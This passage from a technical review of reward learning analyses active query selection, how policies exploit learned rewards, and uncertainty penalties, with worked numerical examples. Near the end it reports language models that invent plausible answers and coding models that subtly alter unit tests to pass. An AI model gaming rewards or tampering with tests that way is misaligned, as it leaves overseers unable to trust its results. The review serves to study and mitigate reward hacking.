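Disagreement between people can expose some errors of this kind. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the difference in reward between two answers by a reliability σ(x), which depends on facts about the person choosing. A person with a negative reliability tends to choose the worse answer, so the model can learn to reverse that person's choices.

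But we cannot tell from the choices alone whether everyone is wrong in the same way, because reversing the signs of all the rewards and all the reliabilities leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore have to assume that part of the reliability function is known in advance. A single specification is like a single person whose reliability the designer has set to 1.

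The variance is still useful for finding gaps in the data, but Puranic and colleagues describe no step of AL-STL that uses it. They could have used it to decide where to record the next demonstration, since demonstrations are the scarce resource when a program computes the labels. Most research on choosing data this way, called active learning, concerns labels that come from people.

### Ratings

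In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand to grasp a box filled with metal bars. An expert rated grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, and a Gaussian process predicted the rating from the forces at the fingertips. After every 15 attempts, the robot updated its policy using the predicted ratings.

After each batch, the program selected the attempt with the highest probability of beating the best rating so far. If the expert had already rated that attempt, the program stopped asking until the next batch. Otherwise it requested a rating only if

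σ(o) / √β > λ

where σ(o) is the standard deviation of the predicted reward, β is the estimated variance of the noise in the expert's ratings, and λ is a threshold. If the ratings have a noise of 20 points and the prediction has a standard deviation of 24, the ratio is 1.2. With a threshold of 1.1 the robot repeats the attempt for the expert to rate, and with 1.3 it doesn't. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 roughly halved the number of ratings, with a moderate loss in performance.

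The real robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of about 150 attempts each. The first trial took 6 ratings and the second took 12. In the third, a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts, and the robot could no longer reproduce its best grasps. The new grasps it tried produced unfamiliar forces, so the variance rose and the program requested more ratings, for a total of 27. The robot eventually found a different good grasp. Using only the ratings from the first trial, it also learned to pick up a wooden pestle.

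With a simple hand-written reward for the total fingertip force, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it level. The expert could include this requirement in the ratings without expressing it in terms of forces.

Daniel and colleagues also compared ratings with demonstrations, using maximum-entropy IRL on a simulated arm that had to pass through one or two points. With one point, the arm scored 995 after five ratings and 983 after five imperfect demonstrations. With two points, demonstrations did better, at 994 compared with 971, but with 20 of each, ratings were slightly ahead. A demonstration gives the robot a route through both points, which it would otherwise have to find itself before anyone could rate it.

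### Comparisons

Researchers disagree about whether to ask people for ratings. Daniel and colleagues argue that a comparison between two attempts provides at most one bit of information, while psychological experiments suggest people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging something that varies in one dimension. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, reply that people struggle to assign numerical rewards, and fit a Gaussian process to comparisons instead.

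Their reward f applies to a whole attempt, which they describe by a few features such as average speed. The probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

P(A) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 · σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the noise in the person's judgement. If σ is 0.5 and A's reward is higher by 1, the person chooses A 92% of the time. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so Bıyık and colleagues modify the RBF kernel to fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary attempt. They also use a Laplace approximation, because the posterior given a set of choices isn't Gaussian. Here it applies to the rewards of the compared attempts, not to network weights.

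To choose the next question, the program calculates the expected information gain for many pairs of attempts:

gain = h(P̄) − average of h(P)

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The first term uses P̄, the probability of choosing A averaged over all plausible reward functions. The second calculates the uncertainty separately for each reward function and then averages the results, so it measures how unpredictable the answer would be if the true reward were known. Three questions with σ = 0.5 show the difference:

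| Question | Expected difference in reward | Standard deviation of the difference | Average probability of A | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical attempts | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Two very different, unfamiliar attempts | 0 | 2 | 50% | About 0.65 bits |
| A familiar good attempt and a familiar bad one | 3 | 0.7 | 99.9% | Less than 0.01 bits |

A rule that picked the question with the least predictable answer would rate the first two questions equally. The answer to the first is unpredictable only because the person has no reason to prefer either attempt, so asking it would waste time. Information gain distinguishes uncertainty caused by label noise from uncertainty caused by lack of data, and it also favours questions that people find easy to answer.

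The average P̄ has the exact formula Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2σ² + g)), where μ_A and μ_B are the predicted rewards and g is the variance of their difference. For the second term, Bıyık and colleagues give an approximation that does not match their choice model. When g is 0 and the rewards differ, the approximation gives a positive information gain although there is nothing left to learn. Replacing σ² with 2σ² in that term corrects the mismatch.

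The method was tested in two simulations, one of driving and one of throwing an object into baskets, with up to 200 questions and five repetitions. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing questions by information gain was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random.

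The size of that advantage depended on the test set. Most randomly generated attempts were uninteresting, such as a car moving slightly back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues selected a varied set for testing. They point out that if the test set were too large, it would consist mostly of uninteresting attempts, and random questions could appear equally good or better.

In the user study, ten people taught a real robot to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot varied only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. Everyone answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions for testing. They then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

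| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, questions chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The differences are statistically significant, but there were only 50 test answers, so 74% and 62% correspond to 37 and 31 correct answers. The comparison with the linear model is also one-sided, because a linear reward is always highest at the edge of the range of possible shots, never in the middle. The comparison with random questions is fairer, and suggests that the choice of questions matters when a person answers only 15. It doesn't show how many random questions would have achieved the same result.

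### Questions that affect the policy

Learning the reward accurately everywhere can waste questions. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food but has time for only four moves. The two routes that might be best both include a cherry and no pear, and differ only in whether the robot collects an apple or some corn. The robot therefore needs ratings for only the apple and the corn, not all four foods.

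Their method, IDRL, draws several reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy on each. It then finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and chooses the question that is expected to reduce this uncertainty most. With a Gaussian process, the calculation is exact for ratings:

Var(G₁ − G₂) = (d₁ − d₂)ᵀ Σ (d₁ − d₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two policies. d₁ and d₂ list how often each policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted, and Σ contains the posterior covariances between the states' rewards. If both policies visit a state equally often, its entry in d₁ − d₂ is zero. If we ignore discounting in the food example and assume the rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1, the variance of G₁ − G₂ is 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 2.

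Lindner and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. They fitted a reward model to 20 ratings from a program that rated short clips of movement, then trained a policy on that model. The table shows the regret, which is how far the policy's return falls below that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the questions were chosen | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
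|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best clip so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the corridor, choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, whereas in the mini-golf study it did. But the two studies measured success differently. Bıyık and colleagues mainly measured how well the model predicted choices between varied attempts, which requires knowing the reward over a wide range, while in the corridor only the reward along the robot's route matters. On a simpler driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain.

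IDRL's main drawback is computation time, since it has to train extra policies. With 20 updates it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) had earlier introduced expected policy divergence, which selects the question expected to change the current policy most. It requires updating the policy for every possible answer, and Lindner and colleagues found that this took too much computation to run on the corridor tasks. On small grids it was less effective than IDRL, because a large change in the policy isn't necessarily an improvement.

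Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural network and a last-layer Laplace approximation, and tested it with 1,400 comparisons on eight simulated control tasks. On average, it learned faster than choosing questions at random, but the results varied by task. It was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on Walker2d and worse on HalfCheetah. They suspect that much of the variation came from the candidate questions available to each method. The Laplace variance may also have been less reliable than the Gaussian process's.

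As they acknowledge, a reward model built this way may also work poorly in a new environment, because it is accurate only where the original decision required accuracy. If the robot later has to choose between the cherry and the pear, it will have no ratings for either.

### Larger models and longer question lists

A Gaussian process becomes slow after many queries, so *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a neural network with a last-layer Laplace approximation instead. The method draws one set of rewards from the posterior and selects the candidate with the highest reward. It then chooses a rival using a weighted average of two scores, one favouring strong candidates and the other favouring those whose comparison with the first candidate has the most uncertain outcome.

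They first used it to minimise the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley, from comparisons alone. With two variables, the network's final error was 44% lower on average than the Gaussian process's. With five variables, the network reached the Gaussian process's final error 200 comparisons earlier, after using 20% of its allotted comparisons. With ten variables, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network used all 4,000.

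That failure probably makes Gaussian processes look weaker than they are. A set of 650 comparisons involves at most 1,300 candidates, and a kernel matrix of that size takes about 14 MB. The computer had 13 GB, so something else in the implementation must have used most of the memory. A more careful implementation would still slow down as comparisons accumulate, but the mini-golf study asked only 15 questions, too few for computing demands to be a reason to avoid a Gaussian process.

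The second test used a language model with 70 million parameters, and another model answered the questions instead of people. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version of the method predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for random selection, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Random selection did worse with more data, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large. Cercola and colleagues also report the best of five weightings, which was an equal mixture in the first test but ignored uncertainty when choosing the rival in the second.

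These results support choosing which questions to ask when answers are hard to obtain, but the reduction in questions varies too much between tasks to predict. It also depends on how accurate the variance estimates are. Cercola and colleagues note that in the original work on learning rewards from human comparisons, choosing questions on which an ensemble disagreed made performance worse on some tasks.

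Choosing questions by variance also makes them less likely to reveal consistent errors. In the example where the designer typed 0.3 instead of 3, the standard deviation near the obstacle was 0.01 and the noise level was 0.1. Their ratio of 0.1 is far below any threshold that Daniel and colleagues tried, so a robot using their rule would never ask a person about those states. Reserving some questions for randomly chosen attempts would give the person a chance to notice that the robot passes too close to obstacles.

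## How a policy exploits a learned reward

Errors in a reward model do more damage once a policy trains on it, because reinforcement learning steers the robot towards the states with the highest predicted rewards, including states whose rewards the model overestimates. Reward exploitation occurs when a policy scores highly on the learned reward without doing what the designer intended. It can happen even if the model fits its labels perfectly, because a policy can exploit a missing requirement or the way rewards add up over an episode.

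### Searching for overestimates

Suppose a demonstrated state has a true reward of 0.8, and the model predicts it exactly. The robot can also reach some unfamiliar states, each with a true reward of 0.5. The model's errors on these states are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The policy goes to the state with the highest predicted reward, so it will choose an unfamiliar state if the model overestimates any of them by more than 0.3. The chance of this is about 7% for each unfamiliar state.

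| Unfamiliar states within reach | Chance that the policy prefers one of them | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.15 | 0.50 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A wider search raises the predicted reward but lowers the true reward, because taking the maximum of many noisy predictions selects those with large positive errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern in a wide range of environments, where optimising an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often lowers true performance. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar result for language models, where a reward model predicted people's preferences less accurately among the answers it scored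 highest.

The learned reward usually has similar errors in neighbouring states, so the number of regions with separate errors matters, rather than the number of states. The policy must also encounter an overestimate before it can exploit it, but the cube policy had 10 million training steps to find one.

A Gaussian process can have errors of the same size without this bias. Suppose the true rewards of 100 unfamiliar states vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the Gaussian process, far from its labels, predicts its prior mean of 0.5 for all of them. The typical error is again 0.2, but it now comes from variation in the true rewards rather than in the predictions. Every prediction is below the demonstrated state's 0.8, so the policy stays there. It misses the best unfamiliar state, which has a true reward of about 1.0 on average, but prediction errors don't lead it to a bad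 one.

If the prior and the noise variance are correct, the Gaussian process's posterior mean at each state is the expected true reward given the labels. This also holds for the state with the highest mean, because the policy's choice of state depends on the true rewards only through the labels. The predicted reward for that state can be wrong, but it isn't too high on average.

This argument fails if the kernel is wrong. In the earlier example with labels of 0.5 at s = 0 and 1.0 at s = 1, a length scale of 2 makes the mean peak at 1.13 near s = 1.9. If the table ends at s = 1, the policy will push the cube off the edge. A neural network's predictions don't revert to a prior mean, and a ReLU network's reward can keep rising in a straight line, so policy training can reach an overestimate just by following the slope.

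### Waiting and ending early

A policy can exploit a reward model that reproduces every label exactly. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1.0 and ends the episode, while each step in the neighbouring state earns 0.9, like the last two labels on a ten-step ramp. With a discount factor of 0.95, finishing at once returns 1. Hovering next to the goal for 50 steps returns

0.9 · (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.95) = 16.6

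Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the choice, since finishing then returns 0 and hovering returns about −1.8.

This contradicts the lemma by Puranic and colleagues that adding a constant c to the reward never changes the optimal policy. Their proof adds c at every step forever, which changes the value of every action by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). But if an episode ends after N steps, the change is

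c · (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

For c = −1, this is −1 when N is 1 and −18.5 when N is 50. The lemma therefore holds if every episode has the same length, or if the episode formally continues in a final state whose reward changes from 0 to c. It fails if the robot's behaviour determines when the episode ends and the rewards after that remain 0.

LfD-STL, the earlier algorithm in Puranic's dissertation, has episodes of this kind, which end when the robot reaches the goal or violates a hard specification. For one 5 × 5 grid, the dissertation gives a true reward of 2 at the goal, 0 at obstacles and 1 everywhere else, and states that the actual values are not important. The table tests this claim with a discount factor of 0.99, assuming that the shortest safe route takes eight moves and that there is an obstacle next to the start.

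| Reward | Reach the goal in 8 moves | Wander safely for 100 moves | Hit the obstacle on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 8.7 | 63.4 | 0 |
| Minus 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Minus 2 | −6.8 | −63.4 | −2 |

With the original reward, the best behaviour is to wander. Subtracting 1 makes it best to reach the goal, and subtracting 2 makes it best to crash. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which two reward functions form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one function and lower it under the other. By this definition, a reward function and a shifted copy can be a hackable pair.

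LfD-STL's safety monitor creates another incentive to wait, because it adds robustness to the reward at every step. Puranic compares this to potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a function Φ of the state. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the discounted Φ terms cancel along a trajectory, except for the first and last. LfD-STL adds the robustness itself, so its terms don't cancel. A car that keeps a safety margin of 0.3 collects an extra 0.3 at every step, even when parked, which adds up to 5.5 over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

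Puranic's grid policies mostly reached their goals anyway. This may be because his normalisation made most of the rewards negative, or because training stopped before it found the policy with the highest return. Puranic and colleagues cite the lemma to justify scaling the cube rewards to between −3 and 3. This justification is correct if every episode lasts 50 steps. If episodes stop on success, the arm can increase its return by moving quickly through the negative rewards early on the ramp, then delaying success to collect more of the positive rewards near the end.

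This problem has been documented in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator. The policy's reward for a step increases with D. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A policy could instead return from 2 to 1 once before finishing. With a fully trained discriminator, the reward is 0 for the step back, 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, and 0.48 for the final step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour has a return of 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the demonstrator's route. The discriminator correctly gives the step back a low D, but going back lets the policy collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

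Kostrikov and colleagues tested this reward on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The arm learned quickly once the researchers also learned a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0.

They also showed how well a policy can do just because the reward is positive. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, they fixed D at 0.5 for every step, which made the reward a positive constant unrelated to any demonstration. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning. A good result on a task that rewards survival is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

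*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. A policy trained with a standard adversarial method learned to land from some starting conditions, but from others it hovered over the landing site. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias, and calls the opposite effect, caused by negative rewards, termination bias.

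### Gaps in the specification

Temporal logic prevents some of the errors in hand-written rewards, such as badly chosen weights. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) presents it as a way to address reward hacking, the paper's term for reward exploitation. But an agent isn't penalised for behaviour that the formula leaves out. Puranic acknowledges this in his dissertation, writing that an agent with a misaligned specification will "learn to satisfy what the STL formula represents".

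The cube policy pushes or drags the cube when the target is on the table. This example is harmless because the user cares only about the cube's final position. If the object were a full glass of water, or the table scratched easily, the same formula would give dragging the same score, and the policy could spill the water or scratch the table.

Kapoor and colleagues found another harmless omission on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The benchmark's reward penalizes effort, but their formula requires only that the car eventually reach the top. Their controller still met the benchmark's standard for solving the task, an average reward of 90. An omission has little effect if the easiest way to satisfy the formula also meets the unwritten requirement.

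Their specification for balancing a pole on a cart has a less obvious gap. It requires the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12° of vertical at all times. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it can't exceed 0.1. If the angle is measured in radians, its limit is 0.21, so the pole can lean by about 6° without lowering the score of a centred cart. If the angle is measured in degrees, the pole can lean by 11.9°. The formula is correct, but the score hardly encourages the controller to keep the pole upright.

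None of the four specifications for the driving task in Puranic's dissertation limits speed or requires the car to stop. A car that crosses the goal at full speed satisfies them all, and can get a better time score than one that brakes. Driving this way would be dangerous on a real road, for example if the goal were a parking space with people nearby.

Demonstrations in which the drivers slowed down as they arrived could close this gap, but only if the reward model received speed as an input, which Puranic's driving network did not. In AL-STL, complete replacement would also discard those demonstrations after the first cycle.

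Li and colleagues repeat a well-known hypothetical case in which a robot is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, and so learns to make messes. It is easy to write a temporal logic formula with the same flaw. Suppose the formula is "eventually the robot has put at least 5 items in the bin", and there are 3 items on the office floor. A robot that picks up all 3 gets a robustness of −2. A robot that first tips out a bin containing 4 more items can collect 7, for a robustness of +2. AL-STL would label the second trajectory the better demonstration and give it the higher performance-graph advantage. The formula "eventually always no items on the floor" removes the incentive because it describes the state of the office, not the robot's activity.

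Simple mistakes in a formula can have similar effects. For the door task, the 2023 paper by Puranic and colleagues has a formula requiring the gripper to come within 0.2 of the handle, but the explanation beside it gives 2 cm and the dissertation gives 0.02. If the unit is metres, the published formula is ten times too loose. This probably made little difference, because another formula requires the door to open and the robot can hardly do that from 20 cm away. An equally small mistake in an avoidance rule could cause collisions.

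### Small errors and large losses

A low regression error does not guarantee a good policy, because the error is an average over the data, and the policy may mostly visit states that make up little of the data. Suppose a robot can stay in state A, with a true reward of 0.8, or in state B, where it breaks a safety rule and the true reward is −0.2. Of 1,000 labels, 999 are for A and one is for B.

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Mean squared error | Policy stays in | Total loss |
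|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only about B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0014 | B | 20 |
| Too low everywhere | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.09 | A | 0 |

The loss is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy the robot learns, over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.95. The model with the lower error leads to the worst possible policy. If only one label in a million were for B, the first model's error would be a thousand times smaller, but the loss would still be 20.

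We can say exactly when a low error is enough. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best policy under the learned reward f. Let e(π) be the average absolute difference between f and the true reward over the states that π visits, with later visits discounted. Then

loss ≤ [e(π*) + e(π̂)] / (1 − γ)

This holds because π̂ has at least as high a learned return as π*. Its true return can be lower only if f underestimates the rewards along π*'s path or overestimates those along π̂'s. Now let ε be the average absolute error on the data, and suppose that neither policy visits any state more than C times as often as the data do. Then e(π) is at most Cε for both policies, so

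loss ≤ 2Cε / (1 − γ)

In the example, ε is 0.0012. The learned policy spends all its time in B, which makes up a thousandth of the data, so C is 1,000. The bound is 48, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be below 0.000025. For a fixed dataset that covers every state, a small enough error therefore guarantees a small loss. But no single error level is safe for every dataset, and if the policy can reach states with no data, no finite C exists.

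Five demonstrations of an arm moving through a continuous space leave most states without data. Good demonstrations help with e(π*), since they may pass close to the best route, but they do little for e(π̂), because nobody knows which states the learned policy will visit until it has been trained. Testing on held-out demonstrations has the same limitation.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy can fail if it maximises the reward that best fits people's comparisons. A policy trained on a deliberately cautious estimate is close to optimal if the data cover the right choices. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also measures how well the data cover a policy. Its theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the model can represent the true reward.

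The last assumption fails when the correct reward depends on history but the model receives only the current position, as in the earlier corridor example.

Coverage also changes as the policy trains, so a reward model that was accurate for one cycle's policy may be inaccurate for the next cycle's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives one error bound for data whose distribution stays the same and another for a method that reweights old data to match a changed distribution.

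### Measured cases

The clearest test for exploitation is to freeze a learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this for nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They had first trained a reward model and an agent together, using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play. In most experiments, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so human error can't explain those results.

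The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though they had a finished reward model from the start, which should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed. Exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When the model was still being updated with new labels, clips of exploitative play received unfavorable labels as soon as they became common, and the next version of the model corrected the error.

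Refitting in AL-STL can have the same effect, depending on how the algorithm updates the frontier. Suppose the policy finds an overestimated state, stays there and never reaches the goal, so its attempts have a low performance-graph advantage. With complete replacement, these attempts enter the frontier and their poor scores lower the labels in that region. With the strategic merge, the frontier doesn't change if the attempts score worse than the current trajectories. This protects the good demonstrations, but the reward model isn't trained on the failed attempts, so the next cycle starts with the same error. Training on performance-graph advantage as well may still move the policy away from the overestimated state.

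Neither update rule helps with a gap in the specification. A car that races through the goal gets good scores in every cycle, so refitting reinforces the behaviour.

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining fail. They trained reward models on simulated comparisons for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of data collection while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

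They suggest that the training data are responsible. An original policy trained for 8 million steps supplied mostly high-reward clips, while one trained for 1 million steps supplied clips of all qualities. Their hypothesis is that a reward model trained on little poor or mediocre running can't guide a new policy, which starts by moving at random. The effect did not appear in their small grid environments. AL-STL may still have this problem, because its later frontiers contain mostly good attempts by a trained policy. Its 96% success rate on the cube task doesn't show whether the final reward could train a new policy, because the policy that achieved it trained while the reward was changing.

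Puranic's closest experiment to such a test used the 8 × 8 FrozenLake. He inferred a reward from demonstrations on one map, then trained new agents on three maps with the holes moved, and all of them found a route to the goal. The result is encouraging, but the safety monitor ended any episode in which an agent entered a hole, so the agents didn't rely on the learned reward to avoid them.

In a second environment, McKinney and colleagues traced the failures to individual predictions. An agent earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms connected by a doorway. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the networks had little data about it, and some predicted very high rewards there. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned nearly nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks' predictions, every new policy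 did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

Averaging would have a similar effect in the first table. If five networks had independent errors, the standard deviation of their average would fall from 0.2 to 0.09. The highest of 100 predictions for unfamiliar states would then be about 0.72, below the 0.8 of the demonstrated state.

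A learned reward can also depend on details that happen to accompany success. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined which inputs affected learned rewards' predictions and found that many rewards relied on incidental features of the environment. Such a reward can work in training but fail when the environment changes.

Language models provide more recent examples. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes language models that invent plausible but incorrect answers, and coding models that subtly change the unit tests meant to check their work. Changing the tests resembles the specification gap in the cleaning example, because the model passes the check without solving the problem. *HARVE* (2026) takes pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model, and selects the pairs in which the reward model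 scores the exploitative answer higher. It uses these pairs to find and remove the features that caused the wrong scores.

For robots, the recent evidence is less direct. In the tests by Liang and colleagues described earlier, both Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol missed about three quarters of the setbacks. A policy trained on such a reward could drop an object and pick it up again but lose little reward, and might even be rewarded for the second grasp. But in these tests the models only scored existing videos, and no policy was trained on the rewards. The results therefore show that a policy could exploit these errors, but not how often it would.

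## Methods for limiting exploitation

A policy can exploit overestimates in the reward model, the way rewards add up over an episode, or a gap in the specification. Most of the methods below address the first two. A gap in the specification is harder to deal with because every score computed from the specification has the same gap.

### Penalising uncertainty

The usual protection against overestimates is to train the policy on a cautious version of the reward,

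r̃(s) = μ(s) − β · σ(s)

where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation and β sets the degree of caution. This helps only if σ is large where the model is wrong. In the earlier road example, the labels rise to 0.81 at the goal, which is at position 10, and there are no labels near position 20. With β = 1, three models give position 20 very different rewards:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised reward |
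|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, length scale 2, prior mean 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two networks that disagree | 0.82 | 1.13 | −0.31 |
| Ensemble that agrees on a wrong value | 1.62 | 0.00 | 1.62 |

The policy gains nothing by driving past the goal with the first two models, but no value of β helps with the third because there is no disagreement to penalise.

The Gaussian process's mean was already low at position 20, so the penalty matters more just beyond the labels. In the earlier two-label example, a length scale of 2 makes the mean peak near s = 1.9, past the last label at s = 1. With β = 1, the penalised reward at s = 2 falls to 0.79, below the 0.88 at s = 1. But σ grows slowly at first, so the penalised reward peaks near s = 1.4, still past the last label. Moving the peak back to the label requires a β of a little over 4.

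A large β makes the policy avoid good routes that nobody demonstrated. It can also lead the policy to end episodes early. In the first row of the table, a robot far from the data loses about 1 per step, which adds up to −18.5 over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.95. If hitting an obstacle ends the episode with a smaller penalty than that, crashing gives a higher return.

If the Gaussian process's prior and noise variance are correct, its mean does not overestimate the reward on average, even in the state the policy chooses. Penalizing the posterior standard deviation σ then reduces risk but lowers the expected return. The stronger reason to use the penalty is that the kernel may be wrong, although a wrong kernel can also make σ wrong.

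### How large the penalty should be

Much of the recent work on these penalties concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward fitted to people's judgements. The training objective usually subtracts κ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also uses κ to set the size of the uncertainty penalty.

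They treat the reward of an answer as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who can shift that distribution towards lower rewards. The adversary pays κ for each unit of KL divergence from the original distribution. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

r̃ = −κ · log E[exp(−r/κ)]

This approaches the mean as κ grows, and the lowest reward the model considers possible as κ approaches 0. If the distribution is normal, it is exactly μ − σ²/(2κ). Researchers had already used the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance to combine ensembles, but mostly as separate heuristics.

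Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a reward of 1 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 0.8, and the two formulas give these results:

| κ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the variance formula gives a lower reward than any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate anything beyond the variance, and even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

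The caution in this derivation comes from assuming an adversary. If we instead average over the uncertainty in a Bayesian way, the σ² term changes sign and the reward becomes μ + σ²/(2κ), so the derivation doesn't prove that a policy should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues run no experiments, so it remains open whether setting the penalty from κ works better than tuning it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides the estimated value of an action by 1 plus a multiple of its uncertainty. Singha prefers this to subtraction, which can cut rewards off abruptly at zero. But division lowers only positive values. If an action has a value of −1 and the divisor is 2, the result is −0.5, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

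Singha tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a misleading positive reward. Over the last 100 training episodes, the agent visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard algorithm. Its mean reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with 165.87. Singha attributes the lower reward to avoiding the traps, but a mean that low suggests that the agent also seldom reached the goal. Part of the uncertainty came from disagreement among simulated annotators, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with robots or people.

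### Learning less from uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a method that leaves the rewards unchanged and adjusts how strongly the policy learns from each one. UARM modifies GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely the answer becomes.

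Pan and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a brief tip. The reward model gives 8 to a short, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. Two weaker answers bring the group's mean to 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. The policy therefore learns to write long answers.

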